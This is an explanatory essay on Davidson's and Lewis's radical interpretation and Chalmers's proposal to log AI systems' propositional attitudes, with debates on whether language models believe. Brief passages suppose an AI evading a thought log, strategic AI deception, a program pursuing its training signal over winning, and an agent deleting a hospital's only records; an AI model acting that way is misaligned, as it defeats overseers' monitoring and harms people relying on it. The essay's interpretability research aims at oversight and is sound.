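# Radical interpretation and the beliefs of AI systems

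## How Davidson and Lewis proposed to interpret an unknown mind

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what someone believes, wants and means when the interpreter starts out knowing nothing about that person's mind or language. The American philosophers Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) gave the classic versions in papers that were both titled *Radical Interpretation*, and Lewis's was a reply of sorts to Davidson's. Both wrote about human speakers. David Chalmers has since used both versions in a proposal for working out the beliefs and goals of AI systems.

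The interpreter tries to identify propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief or desire directed at a proposition. Believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining are different attitudes to the same proposition. Belief comes in degrees, called credences when they are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain considers rain four times as likely as no rain. Desires also come in degrees, although the zero point and unit of their scale are arbitrary.

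Speech is the obvious evidence of a person's beliefs, but what they say also depends on what their words mean. In Davidson's example, a man named Kurt says "Es regnet". An interpreter who knew that the words mean that it is raining could infer what Kurt believes, and one who knew what Kurt believes could make a fair guess at the meaning. The radical interpreter knows neither, and a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other. An interpreter who thinks "Es regnet" means that the sun is shining could explain why Kurt says it in the rain by supposing that he is wrong about the weather. Actions similarly depend on both belief and desire. Someone who takes an umbrella may be nearly sure it will rain, or may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet.

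### Davidson's procedure

Davidson came to the problem from the theory of meaning. Gross writes in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that Davidson wanted to know what knowledge would enable someone to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without taking the notion of meaning for granted.

Davidson's interpreter begins by noting which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, but Davidson thought it was a fair starting point. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter can know that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true without knowing which truth Kurt takes it to express. The attitude is also the same for every sentence, so the interpreter does not have to sort out Kurt's finer intentions. A typical piece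 of evidence is that Kurt, a member of a German-speaking community, holds "Es regnet" true at a certain time when it is raining near him.

The interpreter then looks for a theory that fits many such observations. Davidson took its form from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how a finite number of axioms about words and their combinations can yield, for every sentence of a language, a statement of the conditions under which it is true, called a T-sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives an example. One axiom pairs the word "Schnee" with snow, and another specifies that a thing satisfies "x ist weiss" if and only if it is white. With a rule for combining them, these axioms yield the T-sentence that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The number of axioms must be finite because speakers have finite minds yet understand sentences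 they have never heard before.

The hypothesis about Kurt must mention the occasion: whenever he utters "Es regnet", the sentence is true if and only if rain is falling around him at that moment. According to *Davidson*, a reading guide on The Philosophy Forum, the interpreter first fits the framework of elementary logic (names, predicates, quantifiers such as "all", and identity) onto the language, then deals with words such as "now" and "I", whose reference shifts with the occasion, and finally turns to what remains.

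So far nothing connects the rain to the meaning of the sentence, because Kurt could be holding a false sentence true. Davidson makes the connection with the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that Kurt, by and large, believes what the interpreter would take to be true in the same circumstances. This holds belief steady while the interpreter solves for meaning. If Kurt's beliefs about rain mostly follow the rain, then the weather at the times when he holds "Es regnet" true is good evidence of what the sentence means. Kurt can still make mistakes. If he hears a garden sprinkler and says "Es regnet", an interpreter whose theory works elsewhere can treat this as a mistake. But in Davidson's view the interpreter cannot find error nearly everywhere, because there would be no grounds for ascribing beliefs or speech to a creature whose beliefs never came out as largely consistent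 and true.

Finally, the interpreter tests the theory on further cases and revises it. Someone who guessed that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is sunny would soon meet German speakers who hold it true when it is pouring.

Tarski assumed that the right-hand side of each T-sentence translates the left. Davidson could not assume translation without assuming meaning, so he required only that the T-sentences be true. This creates a well-known difficulty, because snow is white and grass is green, so it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies from Davidson. First, an axiom that paired "Schnee" with grass would cause trouble in many other sentences, such as "Das ist Schnee" when speakers say it while pointing at snow. Second, T-sentences are meant to work as laws, which hold even in circumstances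 that never arise. If snow were some other color and grass were still green, German speakers' "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, so the T-sentence about grass fails as a law. Both replies rely on the whole pattern of a community's usage, so one sentence on one occasion settles very little. In *Donald Davidson*, Ernie Lepore and Kurt Ludwig accept truth theories as a way of doing the theory of meaning but argue that the project of radical interpretation fails.

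### Lewis's six principles

Lewis named his subject Karl and stated the problem more abstractly. We are given P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system, which covers how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of the particles in his body, his physical history, and what causes what inside him. The task is to use P to find three unknowns: Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them in our language, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them in his, and the meanings of his sentences.

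Nobody could know P, the complete physical facts about Karl, and Lewis did not think that anyone needed to. He asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", where the first facts are physical and the others concern the mind and language. He imagined an all-knowing interpreter who reasons from P only to dramatize this question. Lewis did presuppose that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe, want or mean, which he called a minimal materialism.

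The interpreter gets from P to the unknowns by using the common-sense theory of persons, the platitudes about how beliefs, desires, meanings, perception and action are normally related. For Lewis, these platitudes implicitly define belief and desire, so a set of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits the platitudes. He drew six principles from this theory, but allowed that some might be redundant and that he might have left others out.

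| Principle | What it relates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl's attitudes and P | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his evidence and circumstances |
| Rationalization | Karl's attitudes and P | Karl's beliefs and desires give good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Karl's attitudes and his meanings | Karl takes part in a convention of uttering sentences only when they are true |
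| Generativity | Karl's meanings alone | Finite and reasonably simple rules yield the truth conditions of his sentences |
| Manifestation | P and Karl's attitudes in his own language | Karl's dispositions to speak normally show what he believes |
| Triangle | Karl's meanings and his attitudes in both languages | Karl's attitudes come out the same in his language and in ours |

Lewis's form of charity looks for a common inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to belief, that would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. This allows for more disagreement than the cruder rule of giving Karl our own beliefs wherever possible. If Karl's evidence has been misleading, charity means ascribing to him the errors that we would have made in his place. Lewis treats desires the same way, with a shared set of basic values in place of the shared method.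 The match is only approximate, because upbringing can also change the method and the values. Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel, for example.

Lewis spelled out the Rationalization Principle with decision theory. List the alternative things that Karl's body could do at a given moment. For each alternative b, take every way w that the world might be, multiply Karl's credence in w given b by the value he sets on w, and add up the results:

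expected utility of b = Σ credence(w given b) × value(w)

The credences and values ascribed to Karl should imply that no option open to him has a higher expected value than what he actually does. "What he does" here means his raw movements, such as his fingers following a certain path. Signing a check does not count, because signing already involves an intention.

The principle of truthfulness introduces language as a social practice. Suppose "Ionlay!" is true in Karl's language when a lion is present. Then Karl should want to avoid saying it unless there is a lion, should come to believe there is a lion when he hears it, and should expect the people he talks with to have the same desire and form the same belief.

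Lewis preferred that the interpreter first use Rationalization and Charity to work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in our language, from his behavior and his history of evidence. At this stage, speech counts as just one more kind of behavior. The interpreter then finds the meanings that best satisfy Truthfulness and Generativity, and finally uses the Triangle Principle to restate Karl's attitudes in Karl's own language. Manifestation should then be satisfied without further work. If the problem could not be solved in parts, Lewis was content to have the interpreter try all complete solutions at once, since he was not offering a practical method.

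Davidson's order is nearly the reverse, and Lewis thought it gave too much weight to language as the vehicle of belief and too little to what people do without words. He suspected that Davidson's problem, taken alone, might have many conflicting solutions, even if the larger problem had only one.

### What each interpreter may use as evidence

Lewis allows the interpreter every physical fact about Karl, so P includes the state of every particle in Karl's brain. Davidson allows more than behavior, though commentators often say otherwise, because his interpreter also knows which sentences Karl holds true. Lewis describes Davidson's problem as a part of his own that starts further along, with Karl's beliefs as expressed in Karl's own language already given. In a passage that appears in *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist*, Davidson contrasts himself with his teacher W. V.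 O. Quine, who liked a behavioristic test, and says that he will "accept frankly intensional attitudes toward sentences, such as holding true".

Davidson's interpreter therefore starts with an attitude that Lewis's interpreter isn't given, but without any facts about the inside of the speaker's head. Lewis included such facts in P in 1974, but his six principles make surprisingly little use of what P contains. His preferred method takes only Karl's behavior and history of evidence from P, and no step uses facts about Karl's brain.

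An example with invented numbers illustrates how far behavior and evidence can go. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs Karl 2 units of value, whatever the weather, and keeps him completely dry. Leaving it at home costs him nothing if the day is dry and some loss if he gets wet. Carrying it is rational if

credence in rain × loss from getting wet > 2

Karl takes an umbrella. One interpreter ascribes to him a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and a loss of 5 if he gets wet. Another ascribes a credence of 0.2 and a loss of 20. His expected loss without the umbrella is 4 on both interpretations, so both make the act rational. Varying the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella would not show which interpretation is right, because on both, Karl takes it when the inconvenience is below 4 and leaves it when the inconvenience is above 4.

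The interpreter can use charity to choose between interpretations that rationalization cannot distinguish. P includes the fact that dark clouds were in front of Karl's eyes before he left. People who see such clouds, and who learn from experience roughly as we do, come to expect rain, so the interpreter should prefer the credence of 0.8 and the modest dislike of getting wet. If the sky had been clear, the same reasoning would have favored the interpretation that Karl thinks rain unlikely but dreads it.

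### Indeterminacy and the subject's kind

Even with the principle of charity, several conflicting interpretations can sometimes satisfy all the constraints equally well. This problem is called indeterminacy, and it goes back to Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells his story of a translator among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" and checks the guess by pointing at other animals and asking "Gavagai?" to see when the speaker assents. But a second translator, who has written down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", will get exactly the same answers, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine held that only the speaker's behavior fixes the meaning, so where behavior leaves a choice open, there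 is no fact about which translation is right. Davidson's interpreter also faces rival theories, so Davidson accepted some indeterminacy.

Lewis accepted less indeterminacy than Davidson. He agreed that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle how to divide those sentences into meaningful parts, as in the rabbit example. He also agreed that when no interpretation fits the principles perfectly, different compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit all the principles perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If anyone proved that they could, Lewis would conclude that some constraint was still missing. He called this a credo, and gave no argument that the missing constraints exist.

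Edward Elliott recounts in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis later came to think that the fit between attitudes and their causes and effects leaves content badly underdetermined. Lewis added presumptions about what a person can intelligibly believe or want, which rule out, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

Lewis (1983) made a larger change in the postscripts he added to the paper in *Philosophical Papers*. He now thought he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state of the 58C counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose a defect in one unit prevents the state from having its usual effects. Someone who studied only this unit would have no reason to read the state as storing that number.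 Yet the unit is still a 58C, and when it is in that state it does have the number in the register.

Lewis treated people the same way. The interpreter needs a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states, and should choose the one that does best across Karl's whole kind, including how its members would have been in other circumstances. Karl might therefore believe he is a fool, even though nothing he does would suggest it, because he is in the state that amounts to that belief in people generally. If several schemes tie, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. Further indeterminacy arises when it is unclear which kind Karl belongs to, since a different scheme may do best for a narrower or broader kind.

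Readers who know only the 1974 paper tend to miss this, and Elliott argues that the paper is the source of many common misreadings of Lewis. One is that an interpreter should make Karl as rational as possible, whereas Lewis thought that common sense credits people with a rough and imperfect rationality. Another is that charity concerns only Karl's evidence and rationalization only his actual behavior, and that the best interpretation is a compromise between the two. Elliott objects that this ignores what Karl would do if his evidence were different. Someone can fear clowns all his life without meeting one, because he would be disposed to run if he did. The umbrella case supports Elliott's objection. If Karl saw rain pouring down, his credence in rain would be close to 1 on either interpretation, but the two interpretations would then imply different behavior. If he loses 10 by carrying an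 umbrella, he would leave it behind if getting wet loses him 5 but take it if getting wet loses him 20.

Lewis took beliefs to be real inner states that cause behavior. Many philosophers instead read him as an interpretivist, someone who thinks that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. On the version they attribute to him, Karl's beliefs consist in nothing more than his patterns of behavior in response to evidence. This is the misreading that matters most for the evidence, and Elliott shows that Lewis repeatedly rejected the view. Lewis later called his own paper too behavioristic and explained that it began as a conversation with Davidson in which "I went rather too far in granting undisputed common ground". On the corrected theory, two people with the same evidence and behavior can have different beliefs if their inner states differ. Lewis added that such cases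 must be exceptional, since a state gets its content from what it does in most members of the kind.

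## Chalmers's proposal to log the thoughts of AI systems

In January 2025 David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, applied radical interpretation to AI in his paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection. When a network receives an input, its units take on levels of activity, or activations, which lead step by step to an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these internal workings to explain what a system does. Chalmers wants them to work out the system's propositional attitudes too, a goal he calls propositional interpretability.

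Chalmers describes the paper as a rough draft. It includes notes to himself about material to add, such as a section on methods of interpretation from philosophy, and its "Conclusion" section is empty. Chalmers's *Curriculum Vitae* lists no published version, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the list has no dated article later than 2024.

### Why a list of concepts is not enough

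Interpretability researchers have had some success in finding concepts inside language models. For example, they have found a pattern of activity that occurs when a model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge. But if the patterns for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing a command to kill humans or a rule against killing them. Adding "not" to the list of active concepts would not settle the question, because the list does not show which word "not" applies to. The system could be representing "do not kill humans" or "kill whatever is not human".

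An interpreter may know the whole proposition that a system represents without knowing the system's attitude to it. A system that represents that a power station will shut down may warn the operators if this is a belief, or try to cause the shutdown if it is a goal. Chalmers wants interpreters to identify both the proposition and the attitude, because together they help predict action. Someone who wants an outcome will normally do what they believe will bring it about, and Chalmers expects AI systems to follow some version of this principle too. He thinks the principle is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire.

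### Interpretation from computational facts

Chalmers distinguishes his project from the two classic ones by the facts available to the interpreter. He describes Davidson's interpreter as limited to behavior (a common simplification), while Lewis's has all the physical facts. Chalmers adds computational interpretation, in which the interpreter works out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. They don't include the masses and charges that Lewis's interpreter had, so the same network could run on two different kinds of chip and receive the same interpretation.

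Lewis called his own problem "not any real-life task", but with AI systems it becomes partly practical. Engineers who have a network's weights can record every activation, run the network again on the same input, change one word or one activation, and compare the results. They can therefore find out what a system would do in circumstances it has never encountered. For example, if a man fears clowns but has never come across one, an interpreter cannot rerun his life with a clown in it, but an interpreter of a network can add a clown to the input and run it again.

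The task is still partly theoretical. The numbers come without labels, so an interpreter who has all of them still needs a theory that connects them to beliefs and goals. Chalmers also mentions the halting problem. No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a system's attitudes depended on a fact of this kind, an interpreter might not be able to identify those attitudes even from a full specification of the system.

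### What a thought log would contain

Chalmers challenges researchers to build a thought-logging system. This is a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI as its input, perhaps with facts about the environment, and produces a running list of the AI's attitudes. He gives a very simple example for a chess program, in which the entries amount to this:

| Type of entry | Content |
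|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgment, with a credence of 0.8 | I will win if I move my queen to the square f8 |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

Lewis had already suggested a format for such entries in 1974. Each entry specifies an attitude, its degree, the time, and a sentence, in our language or the subject's, that expresses the proposition in a certain context. In this format, the second entry in the chess log would be "At its thirtieth move, the program believes to degree 0.8 what the English sentence 'I will win if I move my queen to f8' expresses in this game."

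The word "I" complicates the log. If the program plays against a copy of itself, both copies have the goal "I win this game", but they cannot both achieve it. A log that recorded one goal as "White wins" and the other as "Black wins" would omit what the copies have in common. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, concluded that first-person attitudes like these are not propositional in his sense, and that the sentences in the entries should express properties. On this view, both copies want to have the property of being the winner.

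Lewis restricted his format to belief and desire because he hoped to analyze all other attitudes in terms of these two. Chalmers is open to adding other attitudes. He also thinks an AI might have thoughts that no sentence of a human language expresses, in which case the log would need new notation.

A complete log may be impossible, because a system may have infinitely many beliefs. Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that either Paris is the capital of France or it is snowing in Lima, and any other claim could replace the one about Lima. Most such beliefs are dispositional, meaning that they are inactive but the system could activate them. People have dispositional beliefs about Paris even while they are asleep. Occurrent attitudes are active at a particular time. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights encode its dispositional attitudes and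 its activations encode its occurrent ones. A log could cover only the occurrent attitudes, or only those that matter most on some scale. Alternatively, users could search for all the attitudes that meet a given criterion.

Chalmers also proposes two extensions. Reason logging, which would mostly help ordinary users, would link each attitude to any earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. In the chess log, it would link the goal of moving to f8 back to the judgment about that square, and it might link that judgment back to an earlier one that the opposing king cannot escape. Mechanism logging would record which internal mechanisms were responsible for each attitude, and would mostly help scientists.

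Chalmers does not expect a log alone to make AI safe, because a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it. He also suggests that logging might violate an AI's privacy if future systems are conscious, rational agents with moral status like that of humans.

### Information and use

A thought logger needs a way to infer what patterns of activity represent. Philosophers call theories of how mental states get their content psychosemantics, after a 1987 book by Jerry Fodor. Chalmers argues that an interpreter with a complete theory of this kind, and complete knowledge of a system and its environment, should be able to determine the system's attitudes. No complete theory exists, and perhaps none is possible, but he thinks partial theories for certain systems or attitudes are likely. He takes two conditions from the existing theories.

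The information condition concerns what a state correlates with. Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a certain angle is in view, which is a reason to think they represent such edges. Similarly, if a pattern in a chess network occurs when the program's queen is under attack, and rarely at other times, the pattern may represent that the queen is under attack.

The use condition concerns a state's effects. If researchers artificially strengthen the same pattern while the queen is safe, and the program responds by moving the queen away or defending it, the program is using the pattern as a sign of danger to the queen. Without such a test, researchers can't rule out that the pattern is a byproduct with no effect on the program's moves.

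Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract subjects such as addition or democracy. Use works better for these, but often leaves several interpretations open. Correlation alone also makes it hard to explain mistakes. If flies usually set off a certain state in a frog's brain and bees sometimes do, the state correlates best with "fly or bee", and on that reading the frog is never wrong about bees. Many theories therefore interpret a state by what it is supposed to detect, which they base on the history that shaped it. The frog's state evolved because it helped frogs catch food. For a network, training can play the part of evolution, which is one reason an interpreter needs to know how the network was trained.

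The information condition works like charity in Lewis's method, and the use condition works like rationalization. Lewis's principles apply to Karl's attitudes as a whole, but an interpreter can test the two conditions on one internal state at a time.

Goals depend especially on use. A chess program can have the goal of winning throughout a game in which it is losing badly, so the state that represents this goal need not correlate with winning. Winning is the program's goal because the program chooses moves that would lead to a win if its beliefs were true.

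### Attitudes without minds

Some philosophers would reject the project because they think AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires to log. They may think that belief requires consciousness, understanding or free will. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. He thinks that even a thermostat has goals and representations in some sense. It represents the temperature of a room and acts to keep it at a certain level, and we can predict its behavior from those two facts without supposing that it feels cold.

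Chalmers treats the question of whether AI systems have genuine beliefs as a separate project, called mentalistic interpretability. He thinks the word "belief" covers several related notions, so disputes about which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. His later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* takes a similar approach by ascribing quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to these systems.

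Other philosophers have begun to use the idea. The program of ESPP (2026), the annual meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, includes a talk by Tom-Felix Berger about defining strategic deception by AI in terms of generalized propositional attitudes. Deception is a natural application because a deceiver usually tries to make someone believe something the deceiver does not, and a definition that required consciousness would be hard to apply to an AI.

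Generalized attitudes still need definite contents. We can ask whether a chess program's goal is to win or to lose without first settling whether the program is conscious, but a useful log has to record the correct goal.

### Whether there is a unique log to recover

Marcus Ashby's poster at the same meeting, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), challenged the assumption that there is always one correct interpretation of a system. Ashby starts from interpretivism and takes the best interpretation to be the one that makes the most rational sense of a system's behavior and internal organization. If several interpretations tie, there is no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and the contents of a log would depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. This matters, Ashby notes, because whether an AI agent is trustworthy seems to depend on which beliefs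 and desires it really has.

The chess program illustrates the problem. Suppose it moves its queen to f8, and ignore draws for simplicity. On one interpretation, it wants to win and expects the move to win. On the other, it wants to lose and expects the move to lose.

| | It wants to win | It wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning | 1 | 0 |
| Value of losing | 0 | 1 |
| Credence that the move wins | 0.8 | 0.2 |
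| Credence that the move loses | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of the move | 0.8 | 0.8 |

More games would not help to decide between the two interpretations, because wherever the first ascribes a credence c that a move will win, the second can ascribe the same credence that it will lose. The interpretations then agree on the expected utility of every move in every position, so they predict the same play, and rationalization alone cannot separate them.

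The program's history can help us choose between the two interpretations. Suppose it learned chess by playing millions of games and receiving a signal of the result after each one. Moves like the one to f8 were usually followed by wins. A system that learns from evidence roughly as we do would come to expect such moves to win, so the principle of charity favors the first interpretation. The second requires the program to have learned the opposite of what its games showed, for every kind of position.

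Evidence from inside the program could support the same conclusion. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that is strong in positions the program usually goes on to win and weak in positions it usually goes on to lose. By the information condition, this pattern is a good candidate for an expectation of winning. They could then weaken the pattern whenever the program considers moving its queen to f8. If the program now rejects the move, and generally prefers moves that make the pattern stronger, it is using its expectation of winning to pick moves it expects will lead to a win, whereas a program that wanted to lose would prefer moves that make the pattern weaker.

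Other alternatives are harder to exclude. The program might want to win, or it might want the signal that followed wins in training. Both goals would have led to the same moves and the same rewards during training. Researchers could try to distinguish them by arranging a game in which the program has learned that the signal will follow a loss. But no experiment of this kind could distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of making the opponent lose, because in chess one player wins exactly when the other loses. These two goals resemble Quine's rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. An interpreter who writes down one of them is making a choice, as Ashby says, but the choice doesn't change any prediction about the program's chess.

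Ashby concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify strict constraints that would fix a unique interpretation. Chalmers could partly answer this, because he treats interpretivism as one theory of content among several, and the information condition adds a constraint that does not depend on whether the system's behavior is rational. But he has not shown that information and use together always leave only one interpretation. The chess example suggests that they can exclude some of the most worrying alternatives but will probably leave others.

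Lewis described two ways to ascribe attitudes to someone when the best interpretations are tied. We can ascribe only the attitudes that all of them share, or every attitude that any of them includes. The first way suits a thought log better. If winning and making the opponent lose are tied as goals, the log can still record that the program expects its move to end the game in its favor. If the tie were between wanting to win and wanting to lose, the second way would be misleading, because the log would list both as if the program had conflicting desires. The first way would leave the goal out, and users would at least know that the evidence had not settled it.

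### Differences that a log may hide

Two systems can also have the same attitudes but arrive at them in different ways. Suppose that two AI assistants both believe that a meeting is on Monday and that it is on Monday or Tuesday. The first has stored only "Monday" and works out "Monday or Tuesday" from it when someone asks. The second has stored both, because it heard them from different people. A simple log would list the same beliefs for both assistants. Now a reliable source tells them that the meeting is not on Monday. The first assistant gives up its only stored belief and has no idea when the meeting is. The second gives up "Monday" but keeps "Monday or Tuesday", and concludes that the meeting is on Tuesday.

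The difference already existed, but anyone relying on the simple log would have failed to predict it. The problem arises from counting everything a system could infer as something it already believes, however much computation the inference would take. A log could exclude beliefs that take more than a certain amount of computation to activate, but any particular limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

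Reason logging would distinguish the two assistants in this example, because it would show a link from "Monday" to "Monday or Tuesday" in the first and no such link in the second. Mechanism logging could distinguish cases in which even the reasons were the same. However, a log detailed enough to capture every difference in mechanism would be about as complicated as the network itself, so a researcher might prefer to study the network's mechanisms directly.

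Chalmers accepts that explaining a system's behavior by its algorithm will often predict that behavior better than explaining it by the system's attitudes. But he argues that an algorithmic explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, and that it does not give the system's reasons for acting. It can also miss what different systems have in common. For example, two chess programs that work quite differently inside may both move a queen because they expect to lose it otherwise. These are good reasons to keep a log alongside other tools, but the assistants show why someone who needs to predict how a system will respond to new information should not rely on a list of its beliefs alone.

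### When content depends on the environment

Even complete knowledge of a system's internal workings may not be enough to tell us what its states are about. Externalists hold that the contents of mental states depend partly on the world around the subject. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best-known argument for this in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers and oceans looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. When people on Earth say "water" they mean H2O, while their duplicates on Twin Earth mean XYZ, even if neither group knows any chemistry. If two language models were trained, one on texts from each planet, and had identical weights, externalists could still say that only the one trained on Earth's texts has beliefs about H2O.

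Chalmers partly anticipates the objection, since his definition gives the interpreter relevant facts about the environment as well as computational facts. He admits that it may not be obvious which facts to include, and that some may be unknown.

Chalmers also suggests that a log could record narrow content, which depends only on the subject's internal states. Lewis took this approach too, and Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, calls Lewis's theory the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows of. Lewis illustrates it with Pierre, who has heard of a city under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. The city is London, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. If the city he had heard of under that name had been Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. Lewis thought that the interpreter should ascribe the same beliefs to Pierre in both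 cases, because what governs his behavior is the same.

Chalmers thinks the log can often use descriptions when the interpreter does not know enough about the environment. Instead of "water", the log might use "the clear liquid around here", which would be right for both language models. Such descriptions are usually enough to predict what a system will try to do next, but they may not be enough to work out what it will affect. Suppose an AI agent decides to delete the largest file in the folder it is connected to. Its internal state could be the same whether the folder is part of a test or contains a hospital's only copy of its patient records, so the log would need facts about the environment to show which file is in danger.

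## What behavior shows about a language model's beliefs

A thought logger would read a system's internal activity, but someone who talks to a chatbot can observe only its behavior. According to interpretivism, behavior is enough, because a system has beliefs and desires if they explain well what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that anything we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

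Language models are a difficult case for this view. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of a text, and then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. A chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It can sound as if it has beliefs because its training text came from people who had them.

### Names that models invent

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people wrote and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because whoever wrote the original page used the word to refer to him, even if the wind blew the page into the machine. They think this view can also explain most of the new sentences a model writes, because the words go back to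 human uses and training on intelligible text leads the model to combine them intelligibly.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had called him that before, the model cannot have copied the reference from its training data. In their second case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts, which did not exist until it drew them, and describes the picture using those names. They consider this well within the abilities of current models.

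On a standard theory, a new name refers to something because the person who introduces it intends it to. If the model has no intentions, someone else's must do the work, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** Models without this training can probably invent names just as well.
- **The developers.** Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
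- **The user.** A random text generator could produce the same request by chance, and then no user would have intended anything.
- **The reader.** A frog might evolve to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. Readers could learn from the croak, but it would not be a word.

They conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have intentions, but they have some sympathy for the reply that these names do not refer to anything.

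The picture is the better of their two cases because its named parts are on the page. Most of the clues about Marion Starlight fit both Robespierre and his colleague Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. An interpreter could return to the end of the description and ask the model many times whom it meant. If it nearly always answered "Robespierre", the assumption that it meant him would have predicted its answers. If the answers were divided, there would be little reason to think that the model had picked anyone.

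Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if these explain a wide range of its behavior, so a few names would not be enough to make a model a believer in any case. Lederman and Mahowald look for explanations that are accurate, apply in many circumstances and are easy to use. Explaining an apple's fall by its "desire" to fall is easy, but it predicts nothing unless we can say independently when the apple has the desire. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, does not qualify because treating it as a table of stock replies predicts its mistakes better than treating it as a believer.

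For current models, no other explanation is as simple as ascribing beliefs. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to write that Lu reads French and holds office hours. The full explanation involves billions of learned numbers, whereas "it believes that Lu is a professor" immediately gives the right prediction. This can work even for made-up claims, since a model that invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard will probably put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model's answers about Lu kept contradicting each other, we would have to stop ascribing beliefs about Lu to it. If this happened on every subject, an interpretivist would conclude that the model had no beliefs.

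In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to AI systems. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the more cautious position that our everyday practice of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models gives us a reason to think they have them, though further evidence could defeat that reason. The same practice is a much weaker guide to whether they are conscious.

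### Whether the behavior is stable enough

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them. For an interpretivist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. On this view, a system whose behavior promotes no particular goal has no desires or beliefs, whatever is going on inside it.

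One worry is that a model can do little except write. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water and report back. He thinks the word "belief" was originally used in situations like this, and that we can apply it to AI systems less cautiously as they gain abilities. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models already control robots, and that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires.

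Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of planning in experiments that Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues ran with economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. An earlier version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4 did not change its offers, but it asked for less as a responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents, though they don't consider the evidence from the games decisive. The earlier rounds, which were still in the conversation, could also have changed what kind of answer seemed likely to come next.

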